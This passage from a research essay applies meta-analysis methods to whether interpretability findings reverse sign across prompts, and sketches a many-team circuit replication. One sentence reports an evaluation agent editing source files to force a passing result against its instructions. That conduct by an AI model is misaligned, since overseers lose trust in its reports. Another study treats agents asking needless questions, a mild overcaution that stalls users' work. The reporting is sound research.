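Shorter attempts succeed more often in almost every combination, but fewer errors are associated with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. Ma and colleagues found substantial disagreement about direction for six of 13 continuous measures and three of seven yes-or-no patterns. One of those three patterns, running a test after changing the code, was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. Earlier work on a single framework had suggested it as a good habit.

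The table also shows that I² is a poor guide to whether effects agree in sign. It is highest for the number of steps, where nearly all the combinations have the same sign, and lowest for the error rate, where they split evenly between positive and negative.

Ma and colleagues regard an even split as direct evidence that a behaviour plays opposite roles in different agents, and say that this conclusion does not depend on how precise the estimates are. But we would also expect an even split if the error rate had no relation to success in any combination, since noise would make about half of the estimates positive. The split becomes persuasive only together with I², because an I² of 69% indicates more variation than noise should produce.

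We can estimate how large the opposing effects are by rearranging the formula for I²:

τ² = σ² × I² / (1 − I²)

A typical combination has about 500 attempts, of which roughly half succeed, so the standard error of r is about 0.05, which makes tau for the error rate about 0.08. On these assumptions, about 16 combinations in each direction would have an effect clearly distinguishable from zero, while noise alone would produce about three. So the reversals are probably real, but most are weak. For the number of steps, tau is about 0.17 and the mean is 0.32, which implies that about 3% of true effects are negative. This is consistent with the four negative estimates in the table.

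These are correlations, and Ma and colleagues tried only one small intervention, which made an agent search for the relevant code again after an error. The agent then solved three of 14 bugs instead of two, too small a difference to show that the change helped. They suggest that the association with errors differs because errors indicate trouble in agents that explore at length before editing, but persistence in agents that repeatedly edit and test. They acknowledge that the sign could also change because different agents solve different bugs, which vary in difficulty. All the agents worked on the same collection of 500 bugs, and 33 of the 126 combinations used the same framework, so the estimates are less independent than the model assumes.

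### Can an average over different studies mean anything?

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means* that most meta-analytic averages in psychology are meaningless. They ask readers to imagine a meta-analysis of the effects of walking, which can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them over a cliff. One could convert these outcomes to the same units and average them, but the result would be meaningless. They think the same of averaging the effects of "nudges", a term that covers many different ways of influencing people's choices.

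Their second example resembles the circuit case more closely. A blatant reminder may work well and a subtle one may not work at all, so the average effect of reminders depends on how many studies happened to use each kind. In the six-set example, a team that tested only sets A to D would report an average of 0.46, while a team that tested only C to F would report −0.04. Neither average is the head's effect on prompts in general, because that isn't a defined population.

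Simonsohn and colleagues accept that averages can be informative when the studies use identical manipulations and measures. Researchers who ablate the same head in the same way and always measure the logit difference come closer to this than most psychologists can. But the same ablation can be a stronger intervention on some datasets than on others. Mean ablation, for example, changes little on prompts where the head's output is already close to its average. An effect near zero may then reflect a weak intervention, comparable to a subtle reminder. Even similar designs may not be similar enough to average. In *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), the same three psychologists object to averaging studies that all ask people to flip a coin in private and report the result.

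This criticism largely doesn't apply to a claim of reversal, which doesn't require an average. The effects on sets A and F differ by 1.20, with a standard error of 0.14, and each is clearly distinguishable from zero. Simonsohn and colleagues like forest plots, which show every study's estimate and interval, because they can help readers see why effects might differ. The table of six effects serves the same purpose for the invented head and is more informative than the mean.

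Alongi and colleagues give another reason to show the individual results, using two pairs of invented studies. In the first pair, one study finds a large, precise effect and the other is too noisy to show much. In the second, both studies are noisy but agree. The average effect is about 0.45 for both pairs, and the estimates of tau are similar (0.60 and 0.49). A reader who saw only these summaries would miss that the first pair needs a better second study.

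### Six sets are few, and nobody drew them at random

The random-effects model treats the stimulus sets as a random sample from a population, but researchers pick sets that are easy to generate, already public or likely to cause trouble. If they deliberately looked for prompts on which the head helps, the estimate of 33% is probably too high for ordinary prompts. If they wrote six variations on one template, their estimate of tau is probably too low. Adding prompts or using a better formula for tau can't correct these errors.

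Even with a random sample, six sets would give a very imprecise estimate of tau. To find an interval, we can replace the weights in Q with 1/(σ_i² + τ²), try different values of tau, and keep those for which Q is in the range expected by chance. For the example, this gives a 95% interval for tau from 0.27 to 1.14. If we assume the six signs are correct and treat them as independent draws, two negatives out of six are compatible with any true share of negative effects from about 4% to 78%.

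Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou (2007), in *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses*, found that medical meta-analyses rarely report how uncertain their heterogeneity estimates are. A study with six stimulus sets should report this uncertainty, because an estimate such as "33% of true effects are negative" is much less precise than it sounds.

### When the true effects aren't normally distributed

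A normal distribution extends indefinitely in both directions, so the model will predict some negative effects even where none exist. Replicability-Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* gives an example from research on nudging. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, one model estimated a mean of 0.07 and a tau of 0.52. Although the mean is close to zero, these estimates imply that 40% of true effects are larger than 0.2 and about 45% are negative. Yet of 447 published results, only three were negative and statistically significant. Either researchers left many negative results unpublished, or most of the predicted negative effects don't exist.

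The choice of statistical model can change the sign of the average effect. Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) reanalysed studies on how reminders of death affect people. A standard random-effects model gave an average of 0.81. Another model also used a normal distribution but assumed that negative results were missing. It gave an average of −0.34, because under those assumptions the absence of negative results meant that a great many had gone unpublished. Two methods that don't assume a normal distribution gave averages of about 0.8 and medians of about 0.6.

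The researchers observed the negative effects on sets E and F directly, so these are not artefacts of this kind. A predicted share of reversals deserves more trust when some of the individual estimates are clearly negative and when researchers report every set they tested. If they left out sets on which the head behaved unexpectedly, the problem of missing results returns.

The true effects may also form two clusters. Suppose a head's effect is +0.57 on 60% of stimulus sets and −0.36 on the other 40%. The mean is 0.20 and tau is 0.46, as in the example, but no set has an effect near 0.20. The mean and tau would be the same if the effect were +0.43 on 80% of sets and −0.71 on 20%. A normal distribution with this mean and tau gives 33% negative effects in both cases, while the correct figures are 40% and 20%.

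Six estimates are too few to tell two clusters from a normal distribution. With several dozen sets, a plot of the effects could show a gap near zero, and a mixture model could estimate the size and centre of each cluster. If a head has two typical effects with opposite signs, some property of the prompts probably separates them. A researcher who knew that property could predict the sign of the effect on a new set instead of giving it a one-in-three chance of being negative.

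## Can moderators explain which way an effect goes?

Researchers already know of some moderators, which are properties that predict the sign or reliability of an effect. Negation is one for many truth probes, and agreement between activation differences is one for steering vectors. The amount of text supporting a falsehood may be one for the two reversed heads in Gemma-2b. But it is easy to find a property that fits the datasets already measured, and much harder to show that it matters.

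### Adding a moderator to the model

Meta-regression extends the random-effects model with a term for the moderator:

y_i = b0 + b1 x_i + u_i + e_i

Here x_i is the value of the moderator on set i, b0 is the expected effect when x is 0, and b1 is the change in the expected effect when x rises by 1. As before, e_i is sampling error. The term u_i now covers only the variation in true effects that the moderator does not explain, and its standard deviation is the residual tau.

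Suppose that in the six-set example, sets A, B and C turn out to consist of questions, and sets D, E and F of statements to complete. With x = 1 for questions and x = 0 for statements, b0 is −0.18, the average effect on statements, and b1 is 0.77, which makes the average effect on questions 0.58. Tau falls from 0.46 to 0.21, so the share of the heterogeneity that the moderator explains is

1 − (residual tau² / original tau²) = 1 − 0.043/0.209 = 79%

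If the remaining variation is normally distributed, the effect should be negative on about 81% of statement sets and on fewer than 1% of question sets, compared with about a third of sets overall.

The moderator explains a reversal only if b0 and b0 + b1 have opposite signs. A large b1 is not enough. If the averages were 0.9 on questions and 0.2 on statements, b1 would be 0.7, but the head would do harm on both. The estimates in the example do have opposite signs, but the 95% interval for the average on statements runs from −0.55 to 0.19. The evidence that the head helps on statements in general is therefore weak, although it clearly helps on sets E and F.

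### Why a moderator found afterwards is only a hypothesis

The difference between questions and statements has a standard error of 0.19, which gives a t of about 4.1 and a p-value of 0.015. This p-value is valid only if the researchers chose the moderator before they saw the effects. If they ranked the sets by effect and then looked for something the top three had in common, the p-value means very little. Six random draws from a single normal distribution, sorted into the highest three and the lowest three, give a "significant" t about half the time.

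A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. There are 20 ways to label three of the six sets as questions, and for each we can compute the difference between the two averages. Only the actual labelling and the one that swaps the two types give a difference as large as 0.77 in either direction, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With six sets split evenly, no moderator can give a lower p-value, even one the researchers named in advance. With four sets of each type, there are 70 labellings, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

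A property unrelated to the effect that divides the sets three and three has a 1 in 10 chance of separating A, B and C from D, E and F. Stimulus sets differ in length, topic, syntax, source and much else. If researchers try ten unrelated properties of this kind, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

The datasets that suggested a moderator therefore can't confirm it, so researchers need to test whether it predicts effects on new datasets. In simulations reported in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), meta-regression, which uses moderators to predict effects, gave the most accurate forecasts when the moderators influenced the effects and the forecasts also corrected for publication bias, but a plain average was more accurate when the moderators had no influence.

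Li, Tan and colleagues also used published meta-analyses to forecast the results of two ManyBabies projects, in which many laboratories test the same finding in infants, but the moderators helped little. In one project, on infants' preference for the way adults talk to them, age and experimental method predicted the size of the effect, but not in the earlier meta-analysis. In the other, all laboratories used the same protocol and videos, so most of the recorded moderators hardly varied. They recommend that replication projects vary moderators on purpose. Similarly, researchers can't tell whether the question form matters if all their prompts are questions.

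### The hidden-moderator dispute in psychology

When a replication fails, defenders of the original finding can always suggest that some unmeasured difference between the two studies is responsible. Psychologists call such a difference a hidden moderator. The suggestion is sometimes right, but people can use it to defend any finding against any failed replication unless someone names the moderator and tests it.

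Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki, Brady and Reinero attempted a general test in 2016. They used the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which had tried to replicate 100 studies, and rated how much each study's topic depended on context. Studies with higher ratings replicated less often (r = −0.23, p = 0.024).

The correlation disappeared when Inbar analyzed social and cognitive psychology separately, in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*. It was −0.08 within social psychology and −0.04 within cognitive psychology. The 57 studies in social and personality psychology had much higher ratings for context dependence than the 43 in cognitive psychology, and a smaller share of them had replicated (28%, compared with 53%).

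Van Bavel and colleagues had checked whether the association differed between the two fields, and found that it did not. Inbar points out that this is the wrong check. For example, bearded people are taller on average than people without beards, because most of them are men. Within each sex, beards may have nothing to do with height, so the association doesn't differ between the sexes, but the overall correlation is still misleading.

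Inbar's reply weakens the case for context as a moderator but doesn't refute it. Because there are so few studies in each field, combining the two correlations gives a wide 95% interval, roughly −0.26 to 0.14, which just includes the original −0.23. Inbar acknowledges that cognitive studies may replicate more often because they depend less on context. But the fields also differ in other ways, such as how often they test the same people in every condition, and these data aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

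The same problem arises when circuit researchers compare only a few tasks. If all the natural text in a comparison is longer than the templates, nobody can tell from the results whether naturalness or length changes the sign.

### Many Labs 5

Before data collection for the Reproducibility Project, the original researchers objected to the replication protocols for 11 of the 100 studies. Only one of those 11 replicated. Critics concluded that poor protocols were a likely reason for the failures. This version of the argument was more specific and easier to test.

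In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) revised the protocols of ten of the 11 studies in response to the objections and to formal peer review. One revised study tested undergraduates in a laboratory instead of online workers. Another first showed participants a video about affirmative action, in case they were unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers then ran the old and revised protocols side by side, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites. In five of the ten studies, they could assign participants to a protocol at random.

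| Version of the ten studies | Median sample | Median effect (r) | Significant in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 0.37 | 10 |
| First replications | 85.5 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Many Labs 5, old protocol | 562.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Many Labs 5, revised protocol | 629.5 | 0.05 | 2 |

Ebersole and colleagues ran a meta-regression on 101 effects from individual sites, with the protocol as the moderator. Correlations were 0.002 higher on average under the revised protocols (95% interval −0.04 to 0.04). When the researchers instead compared the two protocols within each study and averaged the differences, the increase was 0.014 (−0.02 to 0.05).

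The true gains varied little across studies, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the near-zero average does not hide large gains in some studies and losses in others. If the gains are normally distributed, most lie between −0.05 and +0.08, far too small to close the gap of about 0.3 between the original effects and the replications. The most promising case was a study about victims and perpetrators of wrongdoing, where the effect rose from 0.02 to 0.09, still well below the original 0.27. One such improvement in ten comparisons could be due to chance.

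Replicators' skill is another possible moderator. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, examined 100 attempts to replicate five studies and found that the replicators' h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite their work, did not predict success. The h-index is a crude measure of skill at running experiments, so this evidence is weaker than that from Many Labs 5.

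Many Labs 5 tested only the changes that experts proposed for ten findings, so other hidden moderators may still matter. But these were the studies where a faulty protocol seemed most likely to explain the failure to replicate, and the experts had the chance to fix the protocol.

### Do prompt edits help some tasks and harm others?

In AI research, task type is an obvious candidate moderator. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise a language model's score. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts, on benchmarks they grouped into five task types. GPT-4o scored each prompt on 12 features, such as how much irrelevant information it contains. They then compared the change in accuracy after edits that raised a feature with the change after other edits, weighting the data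 to adjust for differences in the earlier prompt of each pair.

Some associations changed sign between task types. Edits that added irrelevant or redundant information were associated with a relative gain of 3.2 percentage points on commonsense tasks and a loss of 6.0 points on sequential tasks. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a loss of 1.9 points on commonsense tasks and a gain of 6.2 points on sequential tasks. Only the two sequential results remained significant after correction for the 60 tests in this analysis. Both came from a single dataset, in which the model has to join the last letters of several words, so they may not apply to sequential tasks in general.

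To test whether six headline reversals depended on a single dataset, Gong and Wen left out one dataset at a time and estimated the effects again. They count 15 of the 18 checks as stable, but their table supports a lower count, because the two task types have effects of opposite sign in only seven of those 15. In the other eight, both effects are positive. The effects do have opposite signs in the three checks they count as failures.

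Even a perfect score would not have ruled out a moderator chosen after the fact. In the six-set example, the average stays positive on questions and negative on statements whichever set we leave out, so all six checks succeed. But the split could have come from just sorting the effects.

Two further results in the same paper suggest caution. A score meant to summarise how well each task type responds to optimisation did worse than guessing on task types left out of the analysis (AUROC 0.26), though with only five types this was a very weak test. In the observational data on maths, edits with phrases such as "step by step" went with a loss of 4.8 points. In a small experiment, however, Gong and Wen added a structured instruction to reason step by step, and a small Qwen model's accuracy on 25 maths questions rose from 28% to 60%.

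The two results may not conflict, since the optimisers' phrases were often vaguer than the instruction in the experiment. Optimisers may also add such phrases mainly to prompts that already perform badly, which would make the phrases look harmful. Only an experiment can separate the effect of adding a phrase from the reasons for adding it.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

An attention head's pattern on familiar data might also predict what the model will do on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 small transformers they trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while invalid strings had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly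 by either counting brackets or checking the nesting.

The two rules disagree about strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 such strings. Some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most, although all had been at least 99% accurate on familiar strings.

They then looked for heads that track nesting. A position violates the nesting rule if, counting from the left, more brackets have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks nesting if its attention at the end of the string separates these violations from the other positions. Among two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings rejected most of the unseen strings. The method missed about a third of the models that rejected most of the unseen strings.

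Depth and other training settings predicted the rule even better, but only for settings in the predictor's training data. For models with a new combination of settings, the settings alone did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.54), while the presence of a tracking head still had some predictive value (0.73).

Ablation gave a less simple picture. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens, and the result depended on the type of tracking head:

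| Type of head on the unseen strings | What it attends to | Accuracy on the unseen strings after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Violations | Falls |
| Sign-matching | Violations if the last position is one, otherwise the other positions | Rises |

Accuracy here means the share of strings that the model rejects, as the nesting rule requires. Both types of head were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads worked against the rule. The effects had the same directions when attention patterns were replaced with their averages or heads were ablated one at a time.

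Head type therefore moderates the ablation effect, but it could not have predicted the effect's direction. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues classified the heads by their attention on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy on the unseen strings for both types. Head type itself changed between datasets, as a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the unseen ones.

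The effects of ablation on familiar and unseen strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). This may be partly because ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, which left little variation to correlate. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, another type of head predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but ablating it made almost no difference. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat the opposite effects in the bracket models as proof that this can happen, not as a general rule.

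### Testing a moderator by experiment

When a supposed moderator is a property of the prompt, circuit researchers can change it directly, whereas psychologists can't assign people a different upbringing. Because one run of a model doesn't affect the next, circuit researchers can measure the effect on both versions of every prompt while keeping the model, the head and the ablation the same.

For the six-set example, the most direct test is to swap the forms. Researchers would rewrite the questions in sets A, B and C as statements and the statements in D, E and F as questions. For example, "What is the capital of France? Answer:" becomes "The capital of France is". If the form determines the sign, the average effect should become negative for A, B and C and positive for D, E and F. If something else about the sets determines it, each set should keep roughly its old effect.

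For each pair of prompts, the quantity of interest is

d = (effect of ablation on the question) − (effect of ablation on the statement)

This takes four runs of the model, with and without the head on each version. The meta-regression predicts an average d of about 0.77. If d varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, then 400 pairs in a set give a standard error of 0.05. The full test has these steps:

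1. Before running anything, write down the property, the sign expected at each of its values and the smallest effect that would count.
2. Rewrite every prompt so that only this property changes. Keep the facts, the names and the right answer, and confirm that the full model can still do the task.
3. Write a third version that changes the wording about as much but leaves the property alone, for example a longer or shorter question in place of a question.
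4. Measure the head's effect on all three versions, along with the effects of matched control heads.
5. Report the effect at each value of the property separately for every set, as well as the average d.
6. Repeat the test on stimulus sets that played no part in the search for the moderator.

The results could count against the moderator in several ways:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Each set keeps its old effect after the swap | The property is not the cause |
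| The effect changes in size but keeps its sign | The property affects strength and does not explain the reversal |
| The third version changes the effect just as much | Any rewording, or a change in length, may be enough |
| The control heads change sign too | The change is probably not specific to this head |
| The prediction holds on the six sets but fails on new ones | The explanation is too narrow or depends on a further property |

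If the interval for d includes both zero and the predicted value, the test was too small to show that the prediction failed. But if the test was precise and the prediction failed, researchers should record the failure before they propose another property as the moderator, and then test that property on new prompts. Otherwise the second moderator has no better support than the first had.

Rewriting text rarely changes only one thing. A question has a question mark, a different word order and often more tokens than the matching statement. Activation patching can help isolate the cause because it leaves the words unchanged. If researchers find a direction in the residual stream that separates questions from statements, they can copy the activation along that direction from one version into a run on the other, before it reaches the head. If the head's effect still changes sign, and copying along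 random directions does not cause the same change, the head probably responds to the model's representation of the form rather than to some other difference in the text.

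## How would a many-team replication of circuits be designed?

A circuit replication could follow Landy et al. and Huber et al., who had many teams write their own materials for the same question. Twenty teams would each write two stimulus sets for the same published claim, without seeing the other teams' sets. A central group would then measure the same component's effect on all 40 sets, using the same code and models. In a second arm, the group would keep the sets fixed and vary the analysis.

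No many-team replication of circuits appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest project is a shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), in which three teams tested eight circuit-finding methods on a common benchmark. The task compared methods but did not test whether a claim about a circuit holds on new prompts.

### Choosing the claims

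Each claim must specify a component, a measure, a sign and a range of prompts, as in "In English text, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word that has already appeared." No particular measurement would contradict a vaguer claim such as "Head 10.7 handles repetition."

A dispute about small networks shows why this matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The elements might be, for example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same result as a followed by b. They concluded that the network represents a and b as matrices, multiplies them, and favours the answer whose matrix matches the product.

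*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used an identical setup and reached a different conclusion. A group can be divided into equal-sized blocks, called cosets, in many ways. According to this paper, the network counts how many blocks contain both the correct answer and the candidate it is scoring. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the outputs, because the number of shared blocks correlates with how well the matrices match. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concluded that both papers described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine. Its own explanation failed for some of the 100 networks it tested.

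*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a reason to audit interpretability research and attributes it to inconsistent methods. But the second paper used the same setup as the first, so the disagreement seems to have been mainly about interpretation. Twenty more teams repeating the same measurements would probably have got similar numbers and still disagreed. A many-team project can settle such a dispute only if it measures something that the rival explanations predict differently.

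The gap in replication rates between the first Many Labs project and the Registered Replication Reports suggests that the rate also depends on which claims the coordinators choose. The coordinators could list every eligible claim published in a given period and draw three at random. Two further claims, both about head 10.7, would serve as controls. The head's effect on repeated words should keep its sign, while its effect on the right answer should change sign depending on whether that answer is a repeated word. If the project misses this expected reversal, its failure to find others would be weak evidence that there are none.

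### Writing the stimulus sets

Each team receives a neutral question and a description of the range of prompts, but not the original prompts, the head's number or the predicted sign. Teams may check whether the model answers their prompts correctly, but they may not run ablations, since they could then adjust their prompts until they got the result they wanted. Some heads are well known enough to guess, so keeping this information from teams partly depends on trust.

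Teams also have to disclose whether a language model wrote their prompts. If all 20 teams give the same model similar instructions, their prompt sets may be as alike as if one team had written them all.

### Predictions, exclusions and failure

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) provides an example to follow for the predictions, although a single team did the work. The team studied mathematical solutions that go wrong because a language model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. They used 1,000 solutions from five models and two tasks to choose layers, a steering direction and pass marks, and froze these choices before scoring 2,253 new solutions.

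Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed. One of these was that Phi-4 would be the hardest model to steer, although its layers were the easiest to locate. Subtracting the "minus" direction flipped about 4% of the minus signs that Phi-4 had wrongly written, compared with 24% to 93% in the other models. One of the six failed predictions involved a reversed sign convention, so a registered prediction should include the formula for the effect.

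A prediction also has to name the task. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B contributed to the sign the model wrote. When the model wrongly wrote a plus, the layer opposed it on matrix determinant problems (−0.98 logits) but supported it on integrals (+0.66).

In the many-team project, the original researchers would register a predicted sign for the whole claim, and each team would register one for each of its own sets and for a random sample of the others. If 35 of the 40 effects turn out to be negative, always guessing "negative" would be right 88% of the time. The teams will have shown that they understand what determines the sign only if their predictions are right more often than that.

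The exclusion rules must not depend on the component's effect. A reasonable rule is to exclude a set from the main analysis if the full model gets more than 20% of its prompts wrong. The group should still publish the effects on excluded sets, because a head's effect may be most likely to reverse on prompts that are difficult for the model.

The coordinators also need to define failure in advance. Suppose the claim predicts a negative effect and the smallest effect of interest is 0.1 logits:

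| Result across the sets | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The mean is clearly below −0.1, and under 5% of true effects are above +0.1 | The general claim holds |
| The mean is clearly below −0.1, but 5% or more of true effects are above +0.1 | It holds on average but fails as a general claim |
| The mean and nearly all the sets are within 0.1 of zero | The effect is absent |
| The mean is near zero, with many sets clearly on each side | The sign depends on the prompts |
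| The mean is clearly above +0.1 | The predicted sign is wrong |
| Anything else | Undecided |

If tau is 0.3 and the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5, about 2% of them are above +0.1, so the general claim holds. If the mean is −0.3 instead, about 9% are above +0.1, so the claim fails.

A replication should not count as failed just because it finds a different circuit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, a study of Mamba-2, found two sets of 254 heads that shared only 13, yet ablating the second set had at least as large an effect as ablating the first. The many-team project therefore has each team measure the original component on new prompts instead of searching for the circuit again.

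### How many sets, and how many prompts?

With k sets, N prompts in total, and a standard deviation of σ between prompts within a set, the standard error of the mean effect is

√(τ²/k + σ²/N)

Suppose tau is 0.3, σ is 1 and the budget is 5,000 prompts:

| Allocation | Standard error of the mean | Standard error for one set | 95% interval for tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sets of 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.18 to 0.87 |
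| 20 sets of 250 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| 50 sets of 100 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.24 to 0.38 |

The last column assumes that the estimate of tau is exactly 0.3. With the same total number of prompts, fifty small sets give a standard error a third as large as five big sets do. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error from five sets would fall only to 0.134.

Small prompt sets make reversals harder to study, because the sign of the effect on each set matters. An effect of 0.15 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero with 100 prompts, but more than three with 500.

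The best size also depends on costs. If writing a set costs as much as running C prompts, the mean is most precise for a given budget when each set has

n = (σ/τ) × √C

prompts. When C is 1,000, n is about 105. The proposed 500 prompts per set would be the best choice when C is 22,500, which is plausible because writing takes people's time and running a prompt takes a fraction of a second. The proposed 40 sets would give a standard error of 0.048 for the mean and 0.045 for each set.

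### Models as a further dimension

To run the same test on several models, researchers have to match heads between them. They can't go by a head's number within its layer, which is arbitrary, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. In the earlier paper on generalizability, Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

| Type of correspondence | What the mechanisms have in common |
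|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights |

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing.

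Trott tested the developmental and positional types on 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each, at 16 points in training. At every size, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. It appeared somewhat earlier and rose more steeply in larger models. Its growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, it tended to be layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

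Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the study doesn't show that they affect the output in the same way. But measuring attention suggests a way to match heads without hiding the variation in their effects. The central group could match heads by their attention patterns on neutral text, then ablate them on the teams' stimulus sets.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found an effect that recurred in different models at different depths. They studied AI agents that ask needless questions. Told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, an agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. In each model, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent was about to ask or act, then shifted the activation along the probe's direction just before the agent replied. These are the shares of needless questions that turned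 into actions:

| Model | Depth of the chosen layer | Stronger shift | Milder shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

Random directions flipped nothing at these layers, but Zavattari and colleagues tried them only with the milder method, which barely moved the activations along a random direction. As a stricter control, they built a direction from instructions to always or never ask. At the milder setting, this direction flipped only 5 of 74 questions in Qwen but all 76 in Gemma, where the probe's own direction flipped nine.

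The five models were also the only eligible ones among 13 candidate families, because the others always asked, never asked or couldn't follow the reply format. The effect therefore recurred in every model where the researchers could test it, but this doesn't show that it occurs in language models generally. A many-team project should likewise report how many models it screened.

Zavattari and colleagues wrote down their predictions and a stopping rule before seeing the results. They had a rule for predicting when retraining only the layers around the chosen site would work better than retraining the whole model. The rule failed, and so did a revised version, so they stopped as planned. They don't call this preregistration, because no third party recorded the predictions. A many-team project could deposit its predictions in a public registry.

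Phi-4 was the easiest model to steer in this study and the hardest in the study of sign errors. The two studies intervened in different ways, but the contrast is a good reason to run every stimulus set on every model. The analysis can then separate overall differences between models from effects specific to particular combinations of model and task.

The number of models can limit precision even more than the number of stimulus sets. Suppose the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 between models and 0.3 between stimulus sets. With 40 sets and four models, the standard error of the overall mean is √(0.3²/40 + 0.2²/4), or 0.111, ignoring the small contribution of individual prompts. Doubling the number of sets would reduce it to 0.105, while doubling the number of models would reduce it to 0.085. This calculation assumes the models are a random sample, which they are not. Testing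 several seeds of one architecture would at least support a claim about that architecture.

### Varying the analysis

In the second arm, the central group analyses all 40 sets in six ways, combining three types of ablation (zero, mean, and replacement from another prompt) with two measures (the logit difference and the log-probability of the right answer). These cover only the choices the coordinators thought of, so each team also analyses one other team's set in the way it thinks best, before anyone sees the results.

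Because the measures use different scales, the simplest comparison is how often the sign changes. The group would calculate this rate for pairs of prompt sets under the same analysis, and for pairs of analyses of the same prompt set. If 30% of the prompt-set pairs disagree in sign but only 5% of the analysis pairs do, prompts matter more than analysts' choices for that claim. Mahale's 15,840 analyses couldn't support this comparison because they included only two prompt variants.

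### Checking and updating the results

AI agents can already check some of this work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report, reruns its code and tests whether the findings hold for new data or models. It evaluated 30 projects, 20 of which AI agents had produced. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, such as code that did not run. Because most of the projects were AI-generated, this figure is weak evidence about published papers.

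Human experts identified 87 failures in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 others that the experts had missed. But only one expert reviewed each project. The agent also sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the central group should give such an agent read-only access.

Reproducing a result from scratch is harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they fixed the target result, the tolerance and the computing budget in advance:

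| What the paper's authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents did not stop for lack of computing power. The most common agent error was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and none used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do. The papers also covered machine learning in general. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent system with 32 interpretability methods reproduced 16 papers more reliably than Claude Code did.

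These results favour giving agents the released code and a precise target in a many-team project. They could check that the central group's program ablates the right component, or repeat the measurements on a second computer.

Lan and colleagues propose keeping such results up to date through what they call continuous reviewing. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, and recurring lessons would become guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people following that claim if an assumption turned out to be false. Anyone could then add a forty-first stimulus set after the project ended. The system is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet attracted the users it would need.

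### What would it cost?

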